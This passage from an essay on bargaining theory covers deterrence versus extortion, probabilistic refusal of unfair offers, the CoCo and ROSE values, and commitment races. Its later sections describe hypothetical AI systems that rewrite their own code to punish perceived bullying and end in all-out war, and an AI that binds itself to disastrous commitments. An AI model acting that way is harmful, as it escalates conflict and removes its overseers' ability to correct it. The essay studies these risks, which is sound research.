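Suppose again that retaliation would be 99 times as bad for the Americans as losing West Berlin. Their payoff is 0 if the Soviets leave the city alone, −1 if they lose it without a war, and −100 if they lose it and retaliate. The Americans are the committer, so $G$ is 0 and, in the idealised case, $D$ is −100.

If the status quo is fair, $F$ is also 0. The Americans are asking for no more than their fair share, so the Soviets should always leave the city alone. But if it would be fair for the Western troops to leave, $F$ is −1 and the limit is

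$$\frac{-1-(-100)}{0-(-100)} = 0.99.$$

The Soviets should then take the city slightly more than one time in a hundred, and each time there would be a nuclear war. The two calculations differ only in $F$, which is what the governments disagreed about. The formula turns a view about who should have West Berlin into a probability of war, but it gives neither side a reason to accept the other's view.

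The result is just as uncomfortable when the Americans are the targets. Suppose that refusing the Soviet ultimatum of 1958 would certainly have led to nuclear war, and that war would have been 99 times as bad for the Soviets as gaining West Berlin would have been good. With the status quo as the fair outcome, $F$ is 0, $G$ is 1 and $D$ is −99, so the limit on how often the Americans can give in is again 99%. A Soviet government that understood this would not issue the ultimatum. But if it did so anyway, the Americans would accept nuclear war about once in a hundred times to keep their policy credible, and would otherwise give up the city, even though Eisenhower's declared policy was never to be pushed out.

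The lesson in *Planecrash* is about sharing sweets, and its teachers warn that carrying out counterfactual threats in real life is "much more fraught and complicated than this".

### What disagreement about fairness costs

When the die tells the target to refuse, both sides lose something. How much they lose on average depends on how far apart their ideas of fairness are. Suppose a proposer sincerely thinks that he should keep $k$ of the $10, and the responder thinks that she should get $r$. She accepts with a probability of about $(10-r)/k$, so the share of the money they waste is

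$$1-\frac{10-r}{k} = \frac{k+r-10}{k}.$$

The top of the last fraction is the amount by which their claims together exceed $10.

| Proposer thinks he should keep | Responder thinks she should get | She accepts | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.01 | $5 | 99.8% | $0.02 |
| $6 | $5 | 83% | $1.67 |
| $6 | $6 | 67% | $3.33 |
| $9 | $5 | 56% | $4.44 |
| $9 | $9 | 11% | $8.89 |

Under the rule, two people who disagree slightly about what they deserve waste very little of the $10, but two who each think they deserve $9 waste nearly all of it. Flat refusal would have wasted the whole $10 in every row.

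The waste can also be larger than the amount in dispute. In the Chicken example, the drivers have 4 to share if one swerves. If one driver thinks he deserves the winner's full payoff of 5 and the other thinks he deserves 2, they crash about 3% of the time. Their combined payoff averages −1.8, so they would have done better if both had always swerved. Even rare refusals can therefore waste a lot when refusing destroys much more than an agreement could create.

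In reply to the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful solution, in which each player gets what the other thinks is fair for him. If the first player thinks 12 each is fair, and the second thinks 11 for the first and 13 for himself is fair, the first gets 11 and the second gets 12. Their total is 23, compared with 24 under either player's fair deal. The total would be about 22.4 if the first player accepted the 11–13 split with 80% probability, and 21 if they settled for 10 and 11.

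The weakness of Armstrong's solution is that a player's own idea of fairness affects only what the other player gets. If the second program claimed that it deserved 14, it would still get 12, but its partner would get less than 11. It could therefore punish or threaten its partner without losing anything, and a slightly spiteful program might do so even with nothing to gain. Under Yudkowsky's approach, a player who claims more than the other thinks fair always gets less as a result. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution could avoid all waste without giving agents a reason to lie about what they want.

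People could reduce the waste by adjusting their ideas of fairness after repeated rejections. The children in *Planecrash* do this and reject fewer offers as they keep playing. Among strangers, though, adjusting towards whatever others demand gives them a reason to demand more. If nobody adjusts, the waste continues. Agents could avoid this dilemma if they all calculated fair shares by the same method, such as the Shapley value, but they would first have to agree on the method.

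### How people answer unfair offers

People in ultimatum experiments reject low offers more often than high ones. Yudkowsky compares acceptance rates from one set of experiments with the rule, and gives separate figures for people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong.

| Offer | Limit under the rule | All responders accept | Proposer's average | High scorers accept | Proposer's average |
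|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

Against responders in general, a proposer does slightly worse by offering $4 than $5, and much worse by offering $3 or less. The high scorers accept $4 too often, so a proposer who knew he was facing one would gain by offering $4 instead of $5. Both groups refuse offers of $3 or less much more often than the rule requires.

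Yudkowsky suggests that this harshness may be sensible in a mixed population. Suppose most responders accept a $3 offer with 70% probability, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90, just below the $5 from a fair split. If more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts it with 90% probability, the proposer averages more than $5 by offering $3 to everybody. Holding the proposer just below $5 therefore protects a responder only if most others do the same, and she may have to refuse more often to make up for the doves.

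Responders also consider what the proposer could have done. If they know that the rules stop him from offering more than $2, they are much more likely to accept $2. Ideas of fairness vary between societies too. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes experiments in which a group of Kenyan farmers was less willing to accept low offers than the other group studied. Almost half of the farmers rejected offers of 30%.

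### An experiment with a destructive option

Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game leaves both players where they started. A threat of war is harsher, because carrying it out leaves both sides worse off than failing to agree. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) tested how people bargain when one of them can impose such a loss.

In the experiment, 742 people recruited online were paired to divide 100 tokens. Each pair had 60 seconds to exchange proposals and could not choose an even split. If they failed to agree, each player received a fixed amount between 30 and 60 tokens. Both players knew these amounts beforehand. The amounts and partners changed over 11 rounds. Sometimes the two amounts added up to more than 100, so the pair would do better not to agree.

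In some groups, one player in each pair held a "nuclear option". After a failed negotiation, the holder could cut the other player's payoff to zero and her own to 9 tokens. In other groups, she had to activate the option first, and if she did so during the negotiation, her partner saw a red frame flash on the screen. Players learned only at the end of the experiment whether a partner had used the option, so holders could not build a reputation by using it. A holder who cared only about her own payoff would never have used it.

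About 85% of holders never used the option, and the pairs avoided it in more than 97% of encounters. When negotiations failed, holders used it at most about one time in ten. They used it more when their partner had a lot to lose and they had little to lose. In most situations, participants overestimated how often holders would use it. The most common reason holders gave for using it was retaliation (29%), followed by curiosity (26%) and anger (22%).

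The option still changed how people bargained. When a holder activated it, her partner's offers rose by about 8 tokens. Pairs agreed more often, but mainly when agreeing gained them nothing or made them jointly worse off. The agreement rate for deals that would lose value rose by 10 percentage points if the option was simply available and by 24 if the holder had to activate it, while the rate for deals that would create value did not rise. Joint payoffs fell by more than 3% in both versions. Players without the option bore almost all of the loss, and holders did not gain on average.

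The holders therefore did not gain overall from their threats, which is the result the rule is meant to produce. This happened because bad agreements and the holders' own use of the option offset the gains from better offers, not because their partners had calculated how often to refuse.

In two of the eleven situations, holders who could activate the option as a signal gained by having it. They gained most when a failure to agree would give the holder 30 tokens and her partner 60. In that situation, she averaged 6.7 tokens more than players in the same position without the option, and her partner averaged 9.8 fewer. Without the option, players in her position usually settled for about 40. If 40 is her fair share and she demands 50, her partner should agree just under half the time, as long as a refusal would leave her with 30. If she would certainly use the option after a refusal, $D$ falls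 to 9 and the limit on how often her partner should agree rises to 31/41, or 76%. The partner would then refuse in the remaining quarter of cases and lose everything each time.

The players were strangers playing for a few dollars, and many holders who used the option did so only out of curiosity. Heinicke and colleagues expect people to use such options less readily when the consequences would change lives, but each use would then do far more harm.

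## Bargaining rules under which threats gain nothing

Probabilistic refusal works only if the target already knows what a fair share is. Bargaining theory offers ways to calculate a fair share from the players' options and payoffs, without judging who deserves what. But the standard calculations give a bigger share to a player who can do more harm, so an agent that used them to decide which demands to refuse would treat many extortionate demands as fair.

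### Nash's threat game

John Nash's original theory of bargaining starts from the *disagreement point*, the payoffs $t_1$ and $t_2$ that two players get if they reach no agreement. Among all possible agreements, it selects the one that maximises the product of their gains,

$$(u_1-t_1)(u_2-t_2).$$

If the players care only about money and can pay each other, this means splitting the gain equally. Suppose two people can make $100 together, but one would make $20 alone and the other nothing. The gain is $80, so each gets $40 more than they would alone, and they end up with $60 and $40.

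*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which the players can threaten each other. Each player first chooses a threat to carry out if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, from which the players then bargain. A RAND paper with the same title (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to derive a solution, one from general properties that any solution should have and the other from a model of the negotiation itself.

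When the players can pay each other, it is easy to see what makes a good threat. Let $M$ be the largest total they can earn together. Player 1 then gets

$$t_1+\frac{M-t_1-t_2}{2}=\frac{M}{2}+\frac{t_1-t_2}{2}.$$

His threat does not affect $M$, so he chooses one that makes $t_1-t_2$ as large as possible. Making the other player a dollar poorer is worth as much to him as making himself a dollar richer.

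Nash's players must also carry out their threats even when doing so hurts them, which raises the same credibility problem as nuclear retaliation. Abreu and Pearce (2015) find in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts.

### The CoCo value

Several theorists proposed rival solutions to games with threats. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that the main ones all agree when the players can pay each other. They call the common answer the cooperative-competitive value, or *CoCo value*. If $A$ and $B$ are the two players' payoffs, player 1 gets

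$$\tfrac12\max(A+B)+\operatorname{val}\left(\tfrac{A-B}{2}\right).$$

The first term is half of the largest joint payoff. The second is the payoff player 1 can guarantee himself in an imaginary zero-sum game where each player tries only to come out ahead of the other.

Their example has two hot-dog vendors. The first makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport, and vendors who choose the same place split its customers equally. If they compete, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their highest possible total is $680, with the first alone at the beach and the second at the airport, and an equal split would give each $340. In the zero-sum game both go to the beach, where the first earns $200 more than the second. Half of that difference is $100, so the first gets $100 more than an equal split and the second gets $100 less.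 They end up with $440 and $240, each $140 more than if they had competed.

This seems reasonable, partly because going to the beach is what each vendor would do anyway. The result is less attractive when one player has an option that is useful only for hurting the other. Suppose a gangster owns a shop opposite another shopkeeper's. She earns $1,000 a day if she opens. If she stays closed, some of her customers come to him and he earns an extra $400. He can also smash her windows, which costs her $1,200 and costs him $200 in risk and trouble. With his payoff first, the game is:

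| | She opens | She stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves her alone | 0, 1,000 | 400, 0 |
| He smashes her windows | −200, −200 | 200, −1,200 |

Without the second row, he can't smash her windows. The largest joint payoff is $1,000, and his half is $500. In the zero-sum game, she opens her shop and comes out $1,000 ahead, so half of that lead, $500, is subtracted from his half. His CoCo share is therefore zero. With the second row, he smashes her windows in the zero-sum game because that brings her payoff down to his. Neither is then ahead, so nothing is subtracted and his share rises to $500. In the real world, he leaves her windows alone, and she opens her shop and pays him half of what she earns.

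A player who can do harm $H$ to the other, at a loss of $c$ to himself, receives $(H-c)/2$ more if $H$ is greater than $c$. Players who expect to divide their gains this way therefore have a reason to invent ways to do each other more harm, even if they never use them.

Despite this, the CoCo value can still be a valid measure of bargaining strength. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative strategic games*, extend it to games with more players and present the result as an estimate of what each player's position is worth, including the player's ability to make threats. Such an estimate should include threats if people give in to them. The problem arises when agents use the value to decide what they will accept.

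### Which assumption to give up

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, prove that the CoCo value is the only rule with certain properties. For games in which both players know all the payoffs, there are five:

- The players earn the largest possible total.
- Adding a fixed sum to one player's payoffs adds the same sum to that player's share.
- If one player always does better than the other, whatever they do, that player's share is at least as large.
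- Adding an option that merely duplicates existing ones, or a random mixture of them, changes nothing.
- Gaining an option never reduces a player's share.

A rule that does not reward threats must lack at least one of these properties. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor gives up the last one, which the proof that threats must be rewarded relies on. Suppose the gangster could do nothing but smash windows, and the shopkeeper could press a button that gave them $500 each. She would press it. By the last property, he cannot get less than $500 once he also has the option of leaving her alone. By the fourth, taking the button away changes nothing, so he still gets at least $500. Diffractor objects to applying the last property here, because even if it may be worth paying a lot to stop somebody who never had an alternative, that is no reason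 to pay somebody who does.

Kalai and Kalai defend the property by arguing that it is natural for an arbitrator to reward players for revealing more options, because this maximises the total. That is a good reason to reward players for discovering a better place to sell hot dogs, but it does not apply to smashing windows, which can only reduce the total.

Diffractor's first proposal replaces the players' worst threats with a different disagreement point. If talks fail, each player must do what is best for him given what the other does. The players may coordinate by a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, so their fallback is a *correlated equilibrium*. They split any gain over this fallback equally. In the window game, smashing costs the gangster $200 whatever the shopkeeper does, so he leaves her alone, she opens, and he gets nothing.

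However, many games have more than one such equilibrium, and the proposal does not specify which to use. A small change in preferences can also greatly change the outcome. Suppose the gangster comes to enjoy smashing windows just enough to be $1 better off overall when he does it. Smashing is now his best choice, so the disagreement point is $1 for him and −$200 for her. They could earn $1,000 instead, a gain of $1,199, and adding half of this to his $1 gives him $600.50. A $201 change in how much he values smashing windows has earned him about three times that amount.

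A commenter on the same proposal says that players would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, though he does not think this decisive, because the scheme probably does not reward honesty anyway. He also objects to dismissing a threat just because the committer would not want to carry it out. An updateless agent chooses whichever policy benefits it most, and that may be a policy of smashing windows when talks fail, in which case it would actually smash them. If so, the fallback has to be justified as a policy for the target, because it does not predict what such a committer would do.

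### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It also assumes that the players can pay each other, and for two players it works as follows:

1. A coin toss gives one player the initiative.
2. That player chooses a move, on the assumption that the other will simply respond in whatever way is best for herself. He can pay her to respond in the way that gives the largest total instead. He needs to pay only enough to leave her as well off as her own best response would, and he keeps the rest.
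3. The second player then offers him that same amount if they both switch to the best outcome in the whole game. She keeps whatever remains.
4. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what he would get with the initiative and without it.

If player 1 has the initiative and makes move $x$, he can extract

$$\max_y\,(U_1+U_2)-\max_y\,U_2,$$

where $y$ ranges over player 2's responses. Let $S_1$ be the most he can extract with any move, and $S_2$ the most that player 2 can extract when she has the initiative. Player 1 gets $S_1$ if he goes first and $M-S_2$ if he goes second, so his ROSE value is

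$$\frac{M}{2}+\frac{S_1-S_2}{2}.$$

The moves can be random. In that case the second player knows the odds but not the result.

In the window game, the shopkeeper gets $1,000 and the gangster gets nothing whoever has the initiative, just as if he had no way to smash her windows. When he has the initiative and leaves her alone, the best combined total is $1,000, but she could earn all of it by opening, so he gets nothing. If he smashes her windows, the best combined total is −$400 and she can get −$200 on her own, so he gets −$200. He therefore does better by leaving her alone. When she has the initiative, she opens, he again does best by leaving her alone, and she gets the whole $1,000.

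Smashing doesn't help him because he can extract only the difference between the best total and her best payoff. The $1,200 of harm to her lowers both equally, so the difference stays the same. His $200 cost lowers only the total, so he ends up $200 worse off. If he enjoyed smashing enough to gain $1 from it, his ROSE value would be $1, compared with $600.50 under the earlier proposal.

Under the ROSE value, a new option can reduce a player's share, unless that player has the initiative. An example is the game of Chicken with the payoffs given earlier, where the drivers can also pay each other. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can only go straight, and his ROSE value is 1. If he gets a steering wheel, the game becomes symmetric and his value falls to 0. The CoCo value gives him 0 in both cases, because it also counts the other driver's threat to crash into him. But anyone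 using the ROSE value has to apply it to the game as it was before a driver throws out his wheel, because applying it only afterwards rewards him for throwing it out.

Diffractor has a stronger argument for the rule in a simple case, in which one player chooses among several actions and the other can only pay him. There, the ROSE value is the only answer that meets five conditions: the players earn the largest possible total, duplicate options make no difference, each player gets at least what he can guarantee for himself, the acting player never loses by having more options, and an option to destroy the other's payoff has no effect. The acting player gets exactly what he could have earned by choosing the action that is best for him, and the other gets the rest of the total. For two-player games in general, Diffractor says that a similar proof exists but that its assumptions are not obvious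 enough to be satisfying.

### What the theorem guarantees

Diffractor's main theorem is that every player's ROSE value stays the same when a game is turned into a *destruction game*, where each player makes an ordinary move and also chooses how much payoff to destroy for each of the others, without losing any of their own. There is a finite limit for each pair of players, and these limits can differ, so one player may be able to greatly harm everyone else while another can do no harm at all. The theorem holds whatever the limits are.

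The share that the rule assigns to each player stays the same. If somebody did use his power to destroy, the victim would still suffer. But the theorem means that players who follow the rule concede nothing to prevent this, so they have no reason to acquire such powers to win concessions.

With two players, player 1 gains nothing by threatening player 2. If he has the initiative and destroys $d$ of her payoff, both terms in the amount he can extract fall by $d$. If she has the initiative, he responds by doing what is best for himself, and hurting her does not benefit him. The best outcome in the whole game involves no destruction, so $M$ does not change either.

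The proof requires that the damage does not depend on what the victim does, but most of the conditional harms that matter do depend on it. For example, a robber intends to hurt a traveller who refuses to pay and to spare one who pays.

### Conditional threats

Diffractor admits this gap. To see how large it is, suppose the gangster has a third option, smashing the shopkeeper's windows only if she opens. If he has the initiative and commits to this, she would lose $200 by opening and make nothing by staying closed, so she stays closed and he gains $400 from her customers. She can then offer him $400 to let her open in peace, which leaves her with $600.

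| Who has the initiative | Gangster gets | Shopkeeper gets |
|---|---|---|
| Gangster | $400 | $600 |
| Shopkeeper | $0 | $1,000 |
| ROSE value (average) | $200 | $800 |

The threat is therefore worth $200 to him, half of what he would gain if she stayed closed. Once the harm is enough to keep her closed, more harm doesn't raise this value. If he could do $1,000,000 of damage at the same cost to himself, his ROSE value would still be $200, while his CoCo share would be $499,900. Diffractor thinks threats are still rewarded under the ROSE value, but in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them rather than how much harm they do.

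The rule also limits each player's payoff to the best he could get in the game without payments. If both players become very good at conditional threats, the result approaches a coin toss in which the winner gets everything he wants. That is much better than a contest over who can build the worse weapon, but a robber still gains by robbing if he gets half of what he demands.

Diffractor later announced a rule meant to close the gap, then found that it had the same weakness. Diffractor then announced a second rule, which he says provably avoids the problem but needs much more work. The announcement does not define the rule or include the proof. For now, the ROSE value is the only rule in this line of work whose details others can check, and it does not make conditional threats worthless.

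### The baker who has already baked

A commenter offered an example in which the ROSE value seems too hard on an honest seller. A baker has made some bread that is worth $4 to Alice, and he can either give it to her or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so under the ROSE value she pays him one cent. Under the CoCo value he would get $2, because that rule treats throwing the bread away as a threat.

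The same commenter's suggested reply is that they should bargain before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice agrees to pay $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want bread, she can agree to pay $2.02 on the days when she does. On average, this covers his costs and leaves him a profit of only one cent.

The baker does much better if he and Alice both have to agree to the sale. Diffractor notes that if a seller values something at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, the ROSE value gives the usual price of $9, halfway between. Likewise, the baker gets $2 if he can name a price and withhold the bread unless Alice pays it. But withholding bread he has no use for is a conditional harm, so he earns his $2 the same way the gangster earns his $200. A rule that made every conditional threat worthless would therefore also leave the baker with one cent, unless it distinguished keeping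 bread from smashing windows. That distinction would have to come from something like the default in a sale, where walking away just leaves the other side where it started.

### Many players and several answers

For larger groups, Diffractor first tried a standard method, the *Shapley value*, which gives each player his average contribution as people join a group in random order. It failed in an example where one of the players is a bomb in a shared house. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it does not, so somebody has to pay it a dollar not to explode. The Shapley value combined with the two-player rule gives the bomb only slightly more than −1, so it has no reason to accept when it could get 0 by exploding. The final version of the ROSE value puts all the players in a random order of initiative and lets each extract what he can from those who come later. Diffractor proves that everyone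 then gets at least what he could guarantee alone.

If the players can't pay each other money, they also need a way to compare their payoffs. The method is to invent a currency, calculate each player's share in it, and check that the players can reach those shares. Even with two players, several outcomes, called *ROSE points*, can pass this check. If Alice prefers one and Bob another, they still have a conflict over which to choose.

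Diffractor's preferred answer is to treat this choice as a new bargaining problem and apply the rule again, repeating for as long as several answers remain. Each round should guarantee both players more if the next one fails, so the amount in dispute should shrink quickly. Diffractor has not proved this, and is unsure how it would work for more than two players. A critic asked what would stop one obstinate player from threatening to ruin everything over the small amount that remained. Diffractor replied that such a player can always exist, but that the others can keep him from gaining by the threat, and pointed to Yudkowsky's method of refusing unfair deals. That method needs a standard of fairness, which the bargaining rule was supposed to supply, so part of the original problem remains unsolved.

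Some of these results hold even when there is more than one ROSE point. If two parties must agree on an outcome, every ROSE point is at least as good for both as a coin toss whose winner picks his favourite outcome among those the loser would accept rather than walk away. Making disagreement worse for both doesn't change these points, unless one party relied on the old disagreement point to limit what the other could demand. For example, if two people have settled on a fair deal and then learn that sharks will eat them if they fail to agree, they should keep the deal.

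### How norms against threats affect arming

Economists have studied a related problem in which preparing a threat uses up resources. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) describes two parties who both claim a piece of land. Each divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. Making more guns improves its chance of winning a fight but leaves less labour for production. Once armed, they can avoid the fight by dividing the land according to a rule that both expected from the start.

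The paper compares three rules. Under *split the surplus*, each side gets what it could expect from fighting plus an equal gain. Under *equal sacrifice*, each side gives up the same amount from its ideal result, the most it could get while leaving the other just willing to settle. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses both the ideal results and the payoffs from fighting, and falls between the other two.

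If the two parties are identical, each gets half of the land under all three rules. But they make the most guns under split the surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice, so equal sacrifice leaves both of them richest. Under split the surplus, a party gets more land if it could expect more from fighting, and guns directly raise that expectation. Under equal sacrifice, guns help only by reducing the other side's ideal result. The comparison is less clear when the parties differ, but in simulations by Anbarci and colleagues, equal sacrifice remained best for both unless they differed substantially. With very unequal parties, there might be no rule that both preferred.

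They suggest that when diplomats condemn threats while their governments keep arming, the condemnation may still be useful because it keeps a norm against threats visible. The model supports this only if the norm changes how the parties expect to divide what they are bargaining over. It does not explain why a party that had acquired more guns would still follow the rule.

The result also depends on the land having diminishing returns. If the parties could freely pay each other, each one's ideal result would be the total minus what the other could get by fighting. Equal sacrifice and split the surplus would then give the same division, so switching between them would not reduce arming. The window game allows free payments, so equal sacrifice would not help the shopkeeper there. Wasted effort is still a concern in that game. If the gangster had to buy equipment before he could smash windows,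 he would pay up to $500 for it under the CoCo value and nothing under the ROSE value. He would pay up to $200 under the ROSE value for the ability to smash them only when she opened.

Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend Nash's theory to several players, where groups can threaten to walk away. They find that a group's threat matters only if the group would do better by leaving. Suppose three people are dividing $12 and would each get nothing alone. They take $4 each. If two of them could make $7 by leaving together, the division stays the same, because they already have $8 between them. If the two could make $10, they must get at least that much, so the division becomes $5, $5 and $2.

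Vohra and Ray ignore a group's empty threat to leave, but they still reward an individual for a better disagreement payoff. If one of the three would get $3 when the talks broke down, she receives that first and the three split the remaining $9 equally, so she ends up with $6 even though she was already getting more than $3. Their groups threaten to leave because they can do better elsewhere, so the theory hardly covers a gangster who would lose by carrying out his threat.

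### What these rules imply for deterrents

The two games with the same payoffs show what each rule does with a deterrent. In the deterrence game the target can take 3 from the committer, and in the extortion game he demands 3 from her. Suppose again that the two can pay each other:

| Rule | Deterrence game: target gains | Extortion game: committer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Committer cannot punish, either value | 3 | 0 |
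| Committer can punish, CoCo value | 0 | 3 |
| Committer can punish, ROSE value | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional threats have no effect | 3 | 0 |

Under the CoCo value, deterrence and extortion both work completely. A rule that made conditional threats worthless would stop extortion, but it would also let a thief take whatever she could. The ROSE value gives a result halfway between these two in both games. An owner who can punish theft still has to let the thief have half of what she could have stolen, and a robber gets half of what he demands.

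None of these rules can fully protect the owner while giving the robber nothing. If a fixed sum is added to all of a player's payoffs, each rule adds the same sum to that player's share, and the two games differ only by such sums. Because of this property, which looked harmless in Kalai and Kalai's list, the rules ignore who originally owned the thing.

If both sides accept one of these rules and can make binding agreements, they do not need a deterrent to prevent a wasteful attack. Suppose a thief would get only 2 from something worth 3 to its owner. Their combined gain is largest if the owner keeps it, so no theft takes place. But a deterrent still lowers what the owner pays the thief to stay away. Under the ROSE value, he pays her 2, all she could have gained by stealing, if he cannot punish her, and 1 if he can.

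Under the ROSE value, the Americans would have kept West Berlin and compensated the Soviets for part of what the city was worth to them. This would have avoided a war if both governments had accepted the rule, agreed on a common measure of the city's worth and trusted each other to keep the bargain. But to Eisenhower, the payment would have looked much like giving in to a threat.

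## When the two sides classify the same act differently

Two parties can both mean to respect deterrents and refuse extortion, and still go to war because they use different criteria to tell them apart. A Soviet leader who took May 1945 as his baseline would have seen the American commitment to West Berlin as extortion, while an American who took 1958 as his would have seen it as deterrence. Both would have been sincere, and neither would have been trying to exploit the other, but each would have resolved not to give way.

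*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives an example of two artificial intelligences that each think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to resist and punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they meet years later, they cannot avoid all-out war.

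The two sides might fight over very little. Suppose they are dividing $100 and get nothing if they don't agree. The first side values every dollar equally, while the second values its share in proportion to the square root of the amount. Nash's solution gives the first side $66.67. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which here gives each side the same fraction of the value it places on the whole $100, gives the first side $61.80. If each side insists on the solution that suits it better, they fight over less than $5. Under probabilistic refusal, the second side would accept Nash's division about 93% of the time, and they would fight the other 7%.

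### Why neither side wants to adjust

A policy of refusal deters a committer who looks at the target's policy before deciding whether to threaten her, so she wants to refuse whatever he does. By the same reasoning, he wants to make his demand whatever she does, because a demand works on a target who looks at his policy before deciding whether to give in. DiGiovanni (2023) uses this symmetry in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* to argue that a commitment to fair terms does not solve the problem of bargaining.

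In the extortion game, where the committer demands 3 from the target, suppose that each side can either fix its policy in advance or adjust to the other's. With the target's payoff first, the results are:

| | Committer adjusts | Committer demands regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Target adjusts | either 0, 0 or −3, 3 | −3, 3 |
| Target refuses regardless | 0, 0 | −13, −2 |

This is a game of Chicken in which committing to a policy takes the place of driving straight. Two updateless agents cannot escape it by waiting to see what the other does, because an agent that responded to what it saw would lose bargaining power. Each has to choose its policy based on what it believed beforehand.

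Suppose that when both adjust, either result is equally likely. Let $s$ be the target's estimate of the chance that the committer will demand regardless. Refusing regardless gives her $-13s$ on average and adjusting gives her $-1.5-1.5s$, so she should refuse regardless if $s$ is below 3/23, or about 13%. By a similar calculation, the committer should demand regardless if he thinks the chance that she will refuse regardless is below 3/7, or about 43%.

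A target who thinks 10% of committers are immovable will therefore refuse, and a committer who thinks 30% of targets are immovable will demand. They collide and get −13 and −2, although neither has made a reasoning mistake. If the target had thought 20% of committers were immovable, she would have paid. The thresholds are the same in the deterrence game because its payoffs differ only by fixed sums.

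According to DiGiovanni, making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem only if nearly every capable agent adopts this policy or if the other side chooses its policy in response. He doubts the second condition. The agent refuses to adapt its own policy to the other side's for fear of exploitation, so it should not be very confident that the other side won't do the same.

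He also doubts that capable agents will all come to reason the same way about bargaining. Two agents may both accept FDT but model the situation differently, pay attention to different evidence, or have learned from different opponents. The best way to bargain depends on whom one meets, so even very capable agents could end up bargaining differently. This weakens the argument that an agent makes its counterpart fair by deciding to be fair itself.

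A commenter objected that an agent could read its opponent's source code, see that the opponent would reject a high demand, and so make a lower one. DiGiovanni answered that the same reasoning works for an agent that has committed to a high demand, because its opponent can read that commitment too. He does not expect extreme demands to be normal, since a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, but he claims that agents with unusual values or beliefs may still find extreme demands worth the risk.

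### Commitment races

If whoever commits first gets its way, both sides have a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo calls this a *commitment race*. It arises among agents he calls consequentialists, who choose only by expected consequences and do not care whether a danger exists because of somebody's earlier malice. He describes them as bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and as cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

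An agent can commit "first" here without committing earlier in time, because two agents may learn about each other by reasoning, long before they meet. If one works out what the other has committed to before making its own commitment, it is the one that has to adjust. So an agent may want to commit before it has thought carefully, especially about its opponent. Kokotajlo was not certain that this would be a serious problem, but he worried about it with AI because software could bind itself by altering its own code, whereas people find lifelong commitments hard to make. He recalled resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he could not really commit to anything at that stage.

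Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He would refuse such an opponent with some probability, regardless of who committed first. He developed his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew each other well had to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He is equally suspicious of a theory in which the ultimatum-game player who thinks less gets $9. But he later said that he did not know how to resolve the underlying problem and had only been describing properties he thought a solution must have.

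Kokotajlo agrees that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably cope, but he is less sure that people will build such agents. An AI might start with an ordinary theory of rational choice and make a disastrous commitment before it could improve on that theory. He also distinguishes being exploited from being harmed. An agent that never gives in cannot be exploited by threats, but an opponent who has already committed to carrying out a threat may still hurt it. Such an opponent need not be stupid, because, as DiGiovanni points out, a strategy can be the best one given what an agent knew when it chose and still turn out terribly for everyone.

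### Soto on updateless agents

An updateless agent has some protection against rash commitments because it does not have to bind itself in a hurry. It can decide later to do what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted. But it still has to decide which information should affect its choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, cites Martín Soto for the worry that agents who use detailed information about each other may be exploited. He argues that an agent can benefit from letting its action depend on what it learns, but that doing so is also risky. In Chicken, an agent that responds to the other driver can avoid a crash, but a driver who expects this response can make it swerve by driving straight.

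If the agent learns everything first and then decides what to use, opponents can exploit the decision itself when it depends on what the agent has learned. If it doesn't, the agent has in effect chosen beforehand. Soto concludes that no rule for making this choice is best for every set of beliefs the agent might have, so updateless agents with different starting beliefs may choose policies that clash.

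Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can always learn something and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted this and said that his argument did not depend on ignorance. The agent may know exactly what its opponent has done, but its earlier self had to decide whether to respond, and may have decided wrongly.

Another reply was that an agent facing a driver committed to going straight should go straight often enough to make him regret the commitment. Soto answered that the other driver might also have a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differed too much from his own. Someone else proposed that an agent ignore what it observes but always respond to what it works out by calculation. An agent following this rule would never have a reason to stop thinking, but it would give in to an opponent whose commitment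 it had deduced, so the rule is safe only if most other agents don't take advantage of it.

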